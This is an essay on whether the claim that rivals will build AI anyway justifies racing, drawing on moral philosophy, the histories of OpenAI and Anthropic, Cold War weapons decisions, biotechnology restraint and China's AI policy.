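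George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George wants to refuse because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more eagerly.

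Utilitarians judge actions by their total consequences, and by that standard George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse. In his view, we are each specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and George would lose his integrity if he had to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans made that useful. Williams didn't think this settled every case. He thought a traveller who could save nineteen prisoners by shooting one himself should probably do it.

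People who care only about consequences don't have to accept Williams's view of integrity, but they still have to check whether the colleague's claims are true. That is unusually easy in this story, where the job already exists and a replacement is ready to start who would do more harm than George. If all that is true, George's refusal prevents nothing, and replaceability is a strong argument for taking the job.

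Small changes to the story weaken the argument. If the laboratory would need two years to find another chemist, George would bring the weapons two years closer by taking the job. That delay could matter a great deal if diplomats were negotiating a ban. George might also be so well respected that other chemists would follow him into weapons research, so his decision would add several researchers rather than replace one.

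The excuse is also much less convincing when many people use it at once. If every chemist who could work at a weapons laboratory dislikes weapons, but each takes a job there because someone else would, the laboratory will be staffed by people who wish it didn't exist. Each is right about what the others would do, but together they could close the laboratory by refusing to work there.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) gives an example of many people sharing an excuse. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one person's bowl of beans. The following week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl contains a hundred beans, and nobody could notice the loss of one, so every bandit goes home believing he has harmed no one, even though the villagers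 are just as hungry as they were the first week.

Glover concluded that when many people's small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for their share, even if it is too small for anyone to notice. An engineer who is one of a thousand people working on a dangerous model therefore can't say that her contribution doesn't matter.

The bean example doesn't quite refute George's colleague. If one bandit stayed at home and the others ate his share, the villagers would be no better off. Derek Parfit took up this harder problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even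 if that act alone makes no difference.

The same could be true of two governments that both built an uncontrollable AI. Each might say, correctly, that the other would have built one anyway. That could excuse one of them for not stopping alone, if stopping alone would have achieved nothing, but it would not excuse either for failing to find out whether they could stop together.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

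This argument helped motivate the founding of the leading American AI companies. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In this early version of the argument, the rival was another American company rather than another country. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he and Altman had founded with others in December 2015.

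Altman was probably right that Google would have continued, since it had bought DeepMind the year before. But Google seems to have been slower than OpenAI, at least in releasing products. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. By 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it kept largely to itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Google had hurried out a competitor. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have released one later, though nobody can say exactly when.

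OpenAI also attracted imitators, several of them its own people. Former employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk started xAI in 2023, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Many of these founders thought they would be more careful or trustworthy than the companies already in the field. OpenAI's 2018 charter anticipated the danger of a competitive race and promised that if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. That promise would have little effect if every company doubted that its rivals were careful enough to deserve the help.

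Anthropic's reasoning is more developed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of AI's builders and of the societies that govern them, and that people were wrong to treat it as fixed. He therefore had to consider how to build AI as well as whether to. When many organisations can build powerful AI, he argues, it matters enormously how carefully they train and test it, whether they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. A careful company could develop better methods and persuade the others to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

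This is a better argument than "someone else will do it" because it includes what the company would do differently. It also gives Anthropic a reason to stop, which inevitability alone would not. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

His evidence that other companies follow is mostly his own experience. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. There is also some public evidence. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. But a company can publish a weak framework or enforce it badly, so publishing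 one doesn't show that the company is equally careful.

Critics answer that each new careful builder is also a new competitor. Anthropic differs most from George in this respect, since he would fill an existing job and keep a worse chemist out of it. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI hired other people and carried on, so there was one more company at the frontier. Anthropic needed impressive models to attract money and staff, and its rivals had to respond to those models.

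Anthropic could reply that researchers, chips and investors' money are limited, so some of what it uses would otherwise have gone to less careful companies. It has also held back at times. It says it had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and decided not to release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. ChatGPT set one off anyway a few months later. This supports Anthropic's view that others won't wait, although some of Anthropic's founders had helped to build OpenAI, the company that released ChatGPT.

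Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He admits to many mistakes in handling this tension but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, criticizes Amodei's earlier essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He complains that Amodei essentially commits himself to racing and rules out doing much about it, on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

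Both sides agree that it matters how companies build AI. They disagree about whether Anthropic has made the industry safer by enough to outweigh the harm of speeding it up, and nobody has measured either effect well. If Anthropic causes the industry to reach superintelligence a year earlier, for example, its influence on other companies has to improve safety more than an extra year of safety work would have. That is possible, but Anthropic is badly placed to judge because its staff and investors gain from its success.

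Anyone who excuses building AI by saying that others won't stop should at least want the others to stop. Amodei partly meets this test. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but his essay proposes legislation that would slow all American developers, including his own company. He also wants the United States to work with China on safety.

The same test is harder for a government to avoid. A single chemist has little influence over other chemists, and a company has only a little more over its competitors. The United States can regulate every AI company on its territory and, with its allies, restrict the supply of advanced chips to everyone else. When its leaders call AI inevitable, they are partly predicting their own decisions.

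## Have states ever held back a powerful technology?

Governments have faced decisions like this before. Some raced to build a weapon because they thought a rival was close to having it, while others gave up a technology that a rival could still pursue. They often overestimated or underestimated the threat from their rivals.

### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany seemed interested in uranium. The worry was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, had stayed in Germany. Most of the scientists who pushed for an American bomb did so because they feared a German one, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin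 of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

But Germany was not racing to build a bomb. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists involved thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The US Army took charge of the American effort, the Manhattan Project, that summer. By 1944 it was using 0.4 percent of US GDP.

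British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), they seem to have made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. The Americans sent their own investigators, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission found papers that convinced its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. In April 1945, the mission reached a cave at Haigerloch that held the German physicists' last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

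Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. When he heard in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one, he resigned. Hardly anyone else did. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they worried about their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

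Intelligence about a German project also helped persuade Stalin to resume nuclear research in 1942, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Secrets that spies took from the Manhattan Project then helped his scientists. Belfield and Ruhl think the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without the American one.

They write that the scientists were surely right to start, given what anyone outside Germany knew in 1942. Continuing after November 1944 needed a different justification, such as ending the war with Japan or getting ahead of the Soviet Union. A government that says it is racing only because of a rival should be able to say what it would do if the rival dropped out, and the Manhattan Project's leaders had no such plan.

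### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949 the Americans made the opposite mistake and underestimated a rival. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August, but American intelligence had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The Atomic Energy Commission then had to decide whether to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which it expected to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

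The US Atomic Energy Commission asked the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The committee gave the project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse it. Their report also asked for more atomic bomb material and more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

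Their main objection was that a hydrogen bomb had no natural limit on its power, which made it useful mostly for killing civilians. Six members called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They doubted that the Russians would have one within a decade. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Russians from trying to build one, and that if the Russians used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

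The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought this could work even without inspectors, because nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries would very probably detect a test. If a country was caught cheating this way, the United States would still have plenty of atomic bombs to retaliate with.

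In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), told President Truman that the commissioners had split three to two against developing the bomb. All five accepted that the Russians could probably build it about as quickly as the Americans. They also agreed that it might add little to the area the United States could destroy by 1956, and that the United States might be more exposed than Russia if the bomb could be delivered by ship.

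Gordon Dean, one of the two in favour, made the case that Truman found more persuasive. He wrote that announcing America would not build the weapon would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly in this field", might shake Western Europe's confidence and would do no good in Moscow. He wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controls first, and to build the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, who was against, replied in effect that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to proceed at full speed.

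On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). The United States never proposed to Moscow the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

Dean was right that the Soviet Union wanted the weapon. A group under the physicist Igor Tamm, including Andrei Sakharov, had been working on a hydrogen bomb since June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. American research may have encouraged them. Klaus Fuchs, who was passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, had attended a secret American conference on the weapon in 1946, according to the Nuclear Museum.

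Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, also thought American restraint would have changed nothing. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on.

But the Soviet programme was well behind. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 was only about one twenty-fifth as powerful, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until November 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory in the 1950s, judged that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. He argued that America's stock of atomic bombs would have kept the country safe even if the Soviet Union had developed the hydrogen bomb first.

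Sakharov and York can both be right. The Soviet Union would probably have built the bomb anyway, and the United States could probably have safely waited to see what the Soviets did. Supporters of the bomb treated the first point as if it ruled out the second, and people who say "if we don't build it, China will" often do the same.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet total at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

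The US Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but Belfield and Ruhl write that officials sidelined their dissent and kept the true figures secret for years. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rapid American buildup brought forward a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

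It is hard to say how much of this build-up the mistake caused. Both countries were already developing missiles, and armed services have their own reasons to want new weapons. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Cold War analysts worried that seeing each side's weapons as a reaction to the other's had badly distorted American arms policy.

Belfield and Ruhl also picked two cases in which Americans overestimated a rival, whereas the Soviet atomic test of 1949 came sooner than most of them expected. Together, these cases suggest that governments need good intelligence before they race, which may be harder to get for AI than for missiles. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fairly easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily chasing something that doesn't exist.

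### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War and had a stockpile. Nixon limited the programme to defensive research and had the stockpile destroyed.

American officials knew little about the Soviet biological weapons programme but assumed there was one. They were willing to give up their own because they thought the weapons added little to the American arsenal. Germs work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap, so poorer countries might have learned from American research how to threaten the United States.

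In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries signed a convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It did not provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

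This is the strongest historical evidence for the race argument's premise that agreements can't restrain a determined rival, because one superpower broke its promise on an enormous scale for almost two decades while the other complied.

The Soviet Union, however, was racing against an American programme that no longer existed. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, wrote after emigrating that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured their old facilities and found no sign of a weapons programme. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and also removed one of the reasons people like Alibek gave themselves for working on it.

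The United States seems to have lost little by stopping. The Soviet Union never used the weapons against it, and the US nuclear deterrent was unaffected. Stopping would have been riskier if the secret Soviet programme had been building something that could overcome a nuclear deterrent, as some people expect superintelligence to do.

### Recombinant DNA, cloning and gene-edited babies

Biologists have also restrained themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria with dangerous new genes might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

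The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. The rules required stronger precautions for riskier experiments and still ruled out the most dangerous ones. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in later years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria that made human insulin.

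Researchers paused some recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months before the 1975 Asilomar conference, and could expect their competitors to lose the same time. But the agreement did not bind those who didn't want one. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was starting to apply the same techniques to germ weapons.

Human cloning has come closer to a lasting taboo. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, dozens of countries banned cloning people, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) notes that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, even though they did not explicitly coordinate and she thinks these technologies would have made them more competitive.

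One scientist, He Jiankui in Shenzhen, broke the taboo. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime.

The Chinese government had little to gain from protecting He Jiankui and taking the lead in genetically improving its population, though someone applying the race argument might have expected it to do so. The editing was crude, any benefit to the country would have taken decades to appear, and the scandal was immediate. Still, He was able to work in secret with a small team, and he was punished only after the children had been born.

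Grace gives other examples of caution slowing a valuable technology. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people think. The vaccine example supports her claim about commercial incentives, but no government saw a rival's strep vaccine as a threat to its survival.

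### What a list of cases can prove

The longest list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned is in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies the governance of AI. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Between 31 and 38 states considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, and most of those programmes ended without a bomb.

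Maas had collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint but warned that many needed much more investigation. A list like this can show that restraint is possible, but not how likely it is, because nobody has a matching list of all the technologies that governments seriously considered and then built.

Some of the cases may also have little to do with restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but batteries were also a serious limitation.

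The research group AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would mainly have fallen on others. By that standard, Nixon's decision is a weak example because he gave up something he thought was nearly useless.

There is also a bias toward undercounting restraint. Maas points out that the weapons countries abandoned are less well remembered than the ones they built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But some apparent cases of restraint are programs that continued in secret. In 1985, a researcher who relied on official statements would have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons.

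### The conditions that helped

The cases suggest four conditions that make restraint easier: people see little military or commercial value in the technology, few people can produce it, outsiders can see who is working on it, and there is a stigma against it. No case needed all four.

| Case | Value as people saw it | Who could build it | How visible the work was | Stigma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
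| Hydrogen bomb | High, though some advisers disagreed | Two countries at first | Tests were easy to detect | Strong among some scientists | Both countries built it |
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Many countries | Easy to hide | Strong | The US stopped and the USSR cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | High | A small scientific field | Researchers published openly | Some fear of accidents | A short pause, then rules |
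| Cloning and editing people | Low in the short term | Many laboratories | Easy to hide until a birth | Strong | Very few attempts |
| Frontier AI | Very high | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Data centres are visible, but their work is less so | Weak, but growing | Undecided |

The biggest obstacle to restraining frontier AI is its commercial value. Maas found that governments gave up technologies more easily when development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain and there were no profitable products along the way. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next one, so a pause costs them money immediately.

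AI is easier to restrain in one respect, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. However, Maas notes that restraint was easier when a single institution controlled a technology. One government could cancel its own nuclear-powered aircraft, but no single government controls all the leading AI companies.

AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons in some ways and easier in others. Fermi and Rabi could rely on detecting a test explosion, whereas a company can train and test a dangerous model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. But they see much less secrecy so far than in the nuclear arms race, because companies that want customers have to show what their models can do.

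Stigma is the condition most likely to change. Many people now use AI at work, and few would support giving it up. But scientists at Asilomar gave up only particular experiments, and Nixon gave up biological weapons without giving up microbiology. A taboo on superintelligence, or on AI that improves itself without human control, would be closer to these precedents than a taboo on all AI.

The table leaves out one factor that favors restraint with AI. A country that loses control of a superintelligence endangers itself, whereas one that secretly stockpiled anthrax mainly endangered other people. Grace argues that if a technology would be a disaster for whoever built it, no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it, though someone might still do so by mistake. The danger can restrain a government only if its leaders believe in it, and at present many don't.

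### A bigger prize than any before

Advocates of racing can reply that none of the technologies people gave up promised as much as AI does. Nuclear powers had very little to gain from biological weapons, and governments have even less to gain from human cloning. Grace herself says that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may belong on her list only because they "just aren't useful". When the United States and the Soviet Union both thought a weapon might be decisive, as with the hydrogen bomb, both built it.

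Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the best examples of states holding back a powerful technology, because the weapons were clearly valuable. South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built. But many of the states that stopped were protected or pressured by a superpower, and neither applies to the United States or China today. History gives very little reason to hope that one of two leading rivals would hold back alone when the potential gains are this large.

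However, how much a country gains by leading in AI depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity as an example of a technology that wasn't a race. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country has electricity today. Nuclear weapons were different because a country without them had no slightly worse version to use in the meantime.

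On this account, AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if a system reached a threshold and then improved itself extremely fast. Its makers would then have almost no time to correct its mistakes, so they would be most likely to lose control in the scenario where winning matters most. If AI develops gradually, a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can catch up. People who dismiss the danger because they consider AI an ordinary technology therefore can't also say that safety has to wait until the race is over.

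Some cases fall between these possibilities. A model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could give one country a military edge for a few months without improving itself. Stealth bombers, Astral Codex Ten's example of a gradual advance, might have changed the outcome of a war fought at the wrong time. A government might reasonably hurry to stay ahead in such areas, as it does with aircraft, but it wouldn't need to treat every AI safety rule as a step towards defeat.

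## Is China trying to build the same thing?

The race argument requires a rival that wants to build advanced AI and can, and most Americans who make the argument have China in mind. But "China" can mean the Communist Party's leaders, several companies that compete fiercely with each other, or a mayor who wants jobs in his city, and these people don't all want the same thing. "AGI" is just as ambiguous. *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, by Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, where the joke is that the place is "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

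### What the government wants

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The council wanted Chinese AI to match the world's best by 2020 and lead in some areas by 2025, and China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030. Schmidt's warning in November 2017 closely matched this timetable.

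China certainly aimed to lead, but a country could meet those targets without building anything like a superintelligence. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks it was safe to read it that way in 2017.

China's main AI policy since August 2025 has been "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are for how widely people use AI, so China could meet them with models well behind the frontier. Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) cites a report that adoption in major Chinese industries had already passed 80 percent, though the figure depends heavily on what counts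 as adoption.

The government's five-year plan of March 2026 went a little further by calling for China to "explore pathways" towards AGI. Qian points out that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the milder translation no longer fits. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and she concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced that AGI will change everything.

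Xi Jinping talks about AI mostly as a source of growth. In July, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI belonged with the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He put the "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more. If he was counting the same industries as the 2017 plan, China met the plan's target about four years early.

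In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, given in Shenzhen on 18 November, Xi (2026) promoted China to business leaders as a huge testing ground for farm robots, self-driving cars and drone deliveries. The next day, at the meeting where Trump rejected "globalist regulation", Xi (2026) asked the region's leaders in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* to "encourage the broad application of AI", but he didn't mention AGI.

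Speeches to foreign audiences, which Chinese state media then publish, are weak evidence of what the government intends, because a leader secretly trying to reach superintelligence first might give the same speeches. The domestic plans are better evidence because Chinese officials have to act on them. Local officials' incentives are consistent with those plans. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, and a mayor can do well on all four without anyone building AGI.

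### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has called it his company's goal since 2023. In 2025, according to Qian, he said DeepSeek was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, has also called AGI his company's long-term aim.

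Alibaba made AGI its primary objective in 2025, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). That September, its chief executive, Wu Yongming, told a company conference that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. This strongly suggests that at least one large Chinese company wants what OpenAI wants.

Some of this is advertising. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. American executives have the same incentives. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", which is close to OpenAI's definition. The bigger difference is that the Chinese labs treated AGI as one long-term goal among several rather than as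 an endpoint.

Many of them also expect to reach it differently. The leading American companies hope to get there by automating AI research. In Zhang's version of self-improvement, a model predicts what will happen in the physical world, acts through a robot, observes the result, learns from it and repeats the cycle. Wu argues that an AI can't keep improving on written data alone, because that data contains only what people have already expressed. Robots need factories, repairs and time, so this loop would run much more slowly than one made of software.

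Some Chinese AI developers are not relying on robots, though. Qian reports that DeepSeek shows no clear interest in them and that Z.ai focuses on coding agents. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute also uses records of its agents' work as training data.

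MiniMax and the institute barely presented any of this as a step towards self-improving AI. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automated coding is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. But an analyst who searches Chinese documents for American terms will miss work like this, and could also be misled by a company that uses those terms to attract investors.

### Money, people and chips

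Chinese companies have far less money to spend on AI than American ones. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. That count leaves out state funds and what established companies spend on their own data centres, but adding them doesn't close the gap. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts American technology companies' commitments for 2025 to 2027 at over $800 billion a year.

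In January 2025 the Chinese state set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years. Much of that is ordinary lending to companies along the supply chain, including robot makers, so it doesn't amount to a Manhattan Project. Graylin and colleagues report that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, which has no conventional business model, and that investors expect the government to guarantee the company's future. Other companies that want to sell abroad often resist state shareholders, because state ownership may make foreign customers distrust them.

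China is stronger in AI talent. According to Graylin, about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there, and researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. But the think tank MacroPolo found that while 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, only 28 percent worked there. China also adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, an advantage that will matter more as data centres grow.

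China is weakest in chips. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading ones. Chinese labs still train their best models largely on recent Nvidia-class hardware they access through partners abroad. The American rule of November 2026 restricts this access.

The Chinese government has made this shortage worse. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them, which may help explain why so many licensed chips never shipped. A government that thought AGI was close and decisive would presumably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about building its own chip industry, which makes sense if it expects a contest lasting decades.

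### How China handles safety

Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, though American opponents of regulation often assume that Chinese companies face none. Graylin has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, so he may be more sympathetic to the country than most. He calls its AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world, and thinks sensible American rules would do the United States little harm.

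China's AI rules, however, are mostly about controlling political content. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) traces the rules on generative AI partly to fears about ideology and regime security after ChatGPT's success. Three years later, regulators were still concerned mainly with keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output. Graylin and colleagues found that biological and chemical misuse got much less attention. They also found that labs paid almost no attention to the risk of losing control of AI, although some safety institutions were starting to take it seriously. Labs generally treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules, but a chatbot that meets the censorship rules could still help someone make a weapon.

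Still, these rules are evidence against the claim that China would never slow down, because they show that the government already delays its own companies' products when it sees a threat to its control. A superintelligence that escaped human control would also threaten the Party's control, so the Party's leaders might slow down if they came to believe this could happen.

Xi has said some of the right things about AI safety. In July he called for early warning and emergency response systems and for AI that is "always under human control". One leading safety researcher at the conference joked that he could have written those passages himself. A government AI safety framework from September 2025 also lists loss of control among the risks. Chinese labs would take these statements more seriously if regulators required them to test for loss of control.

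Abroad, China wants the United Nations to have an important role in setting the rules for AI. At the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, Xi promoted a plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization (Xi, 2025, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II*). Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded it in Shanghai in July 2026. The organisation mainly aims to give developing countries training and access to AI, and China has separately promised 5,000 training places over five years. Xi also objects to governments "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American chip controls.

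Graylin and colleagues heard several people argue that those controls make Chinese AI less safe, because labs short of computing power cut back on testing. This is plausible, but people who want more chips have an obvious reason to say it, and a lab that got more chips might not use them for safety.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the race story in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He argues that the story, in which China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance over the world, began as a fiction "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't deny that Chinese companies compete with American ones.

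In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he also lists the assumptions behind the idea of a decisive lead, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a lead might eventually become permanent. He considers it plausible that AI will reach a point where this happens, but he doubts that China's leaders are acting on the idea.

The documents mostly support him. A commission that advises the US Congress called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, while China's State Council asked for smarter devices. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) draws the same contrast between China's long-term development goals and Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

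Rendall and colleagues similarly concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They add that the American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it keeps loosening its controls on chips. They think some Americans who say there is a race believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

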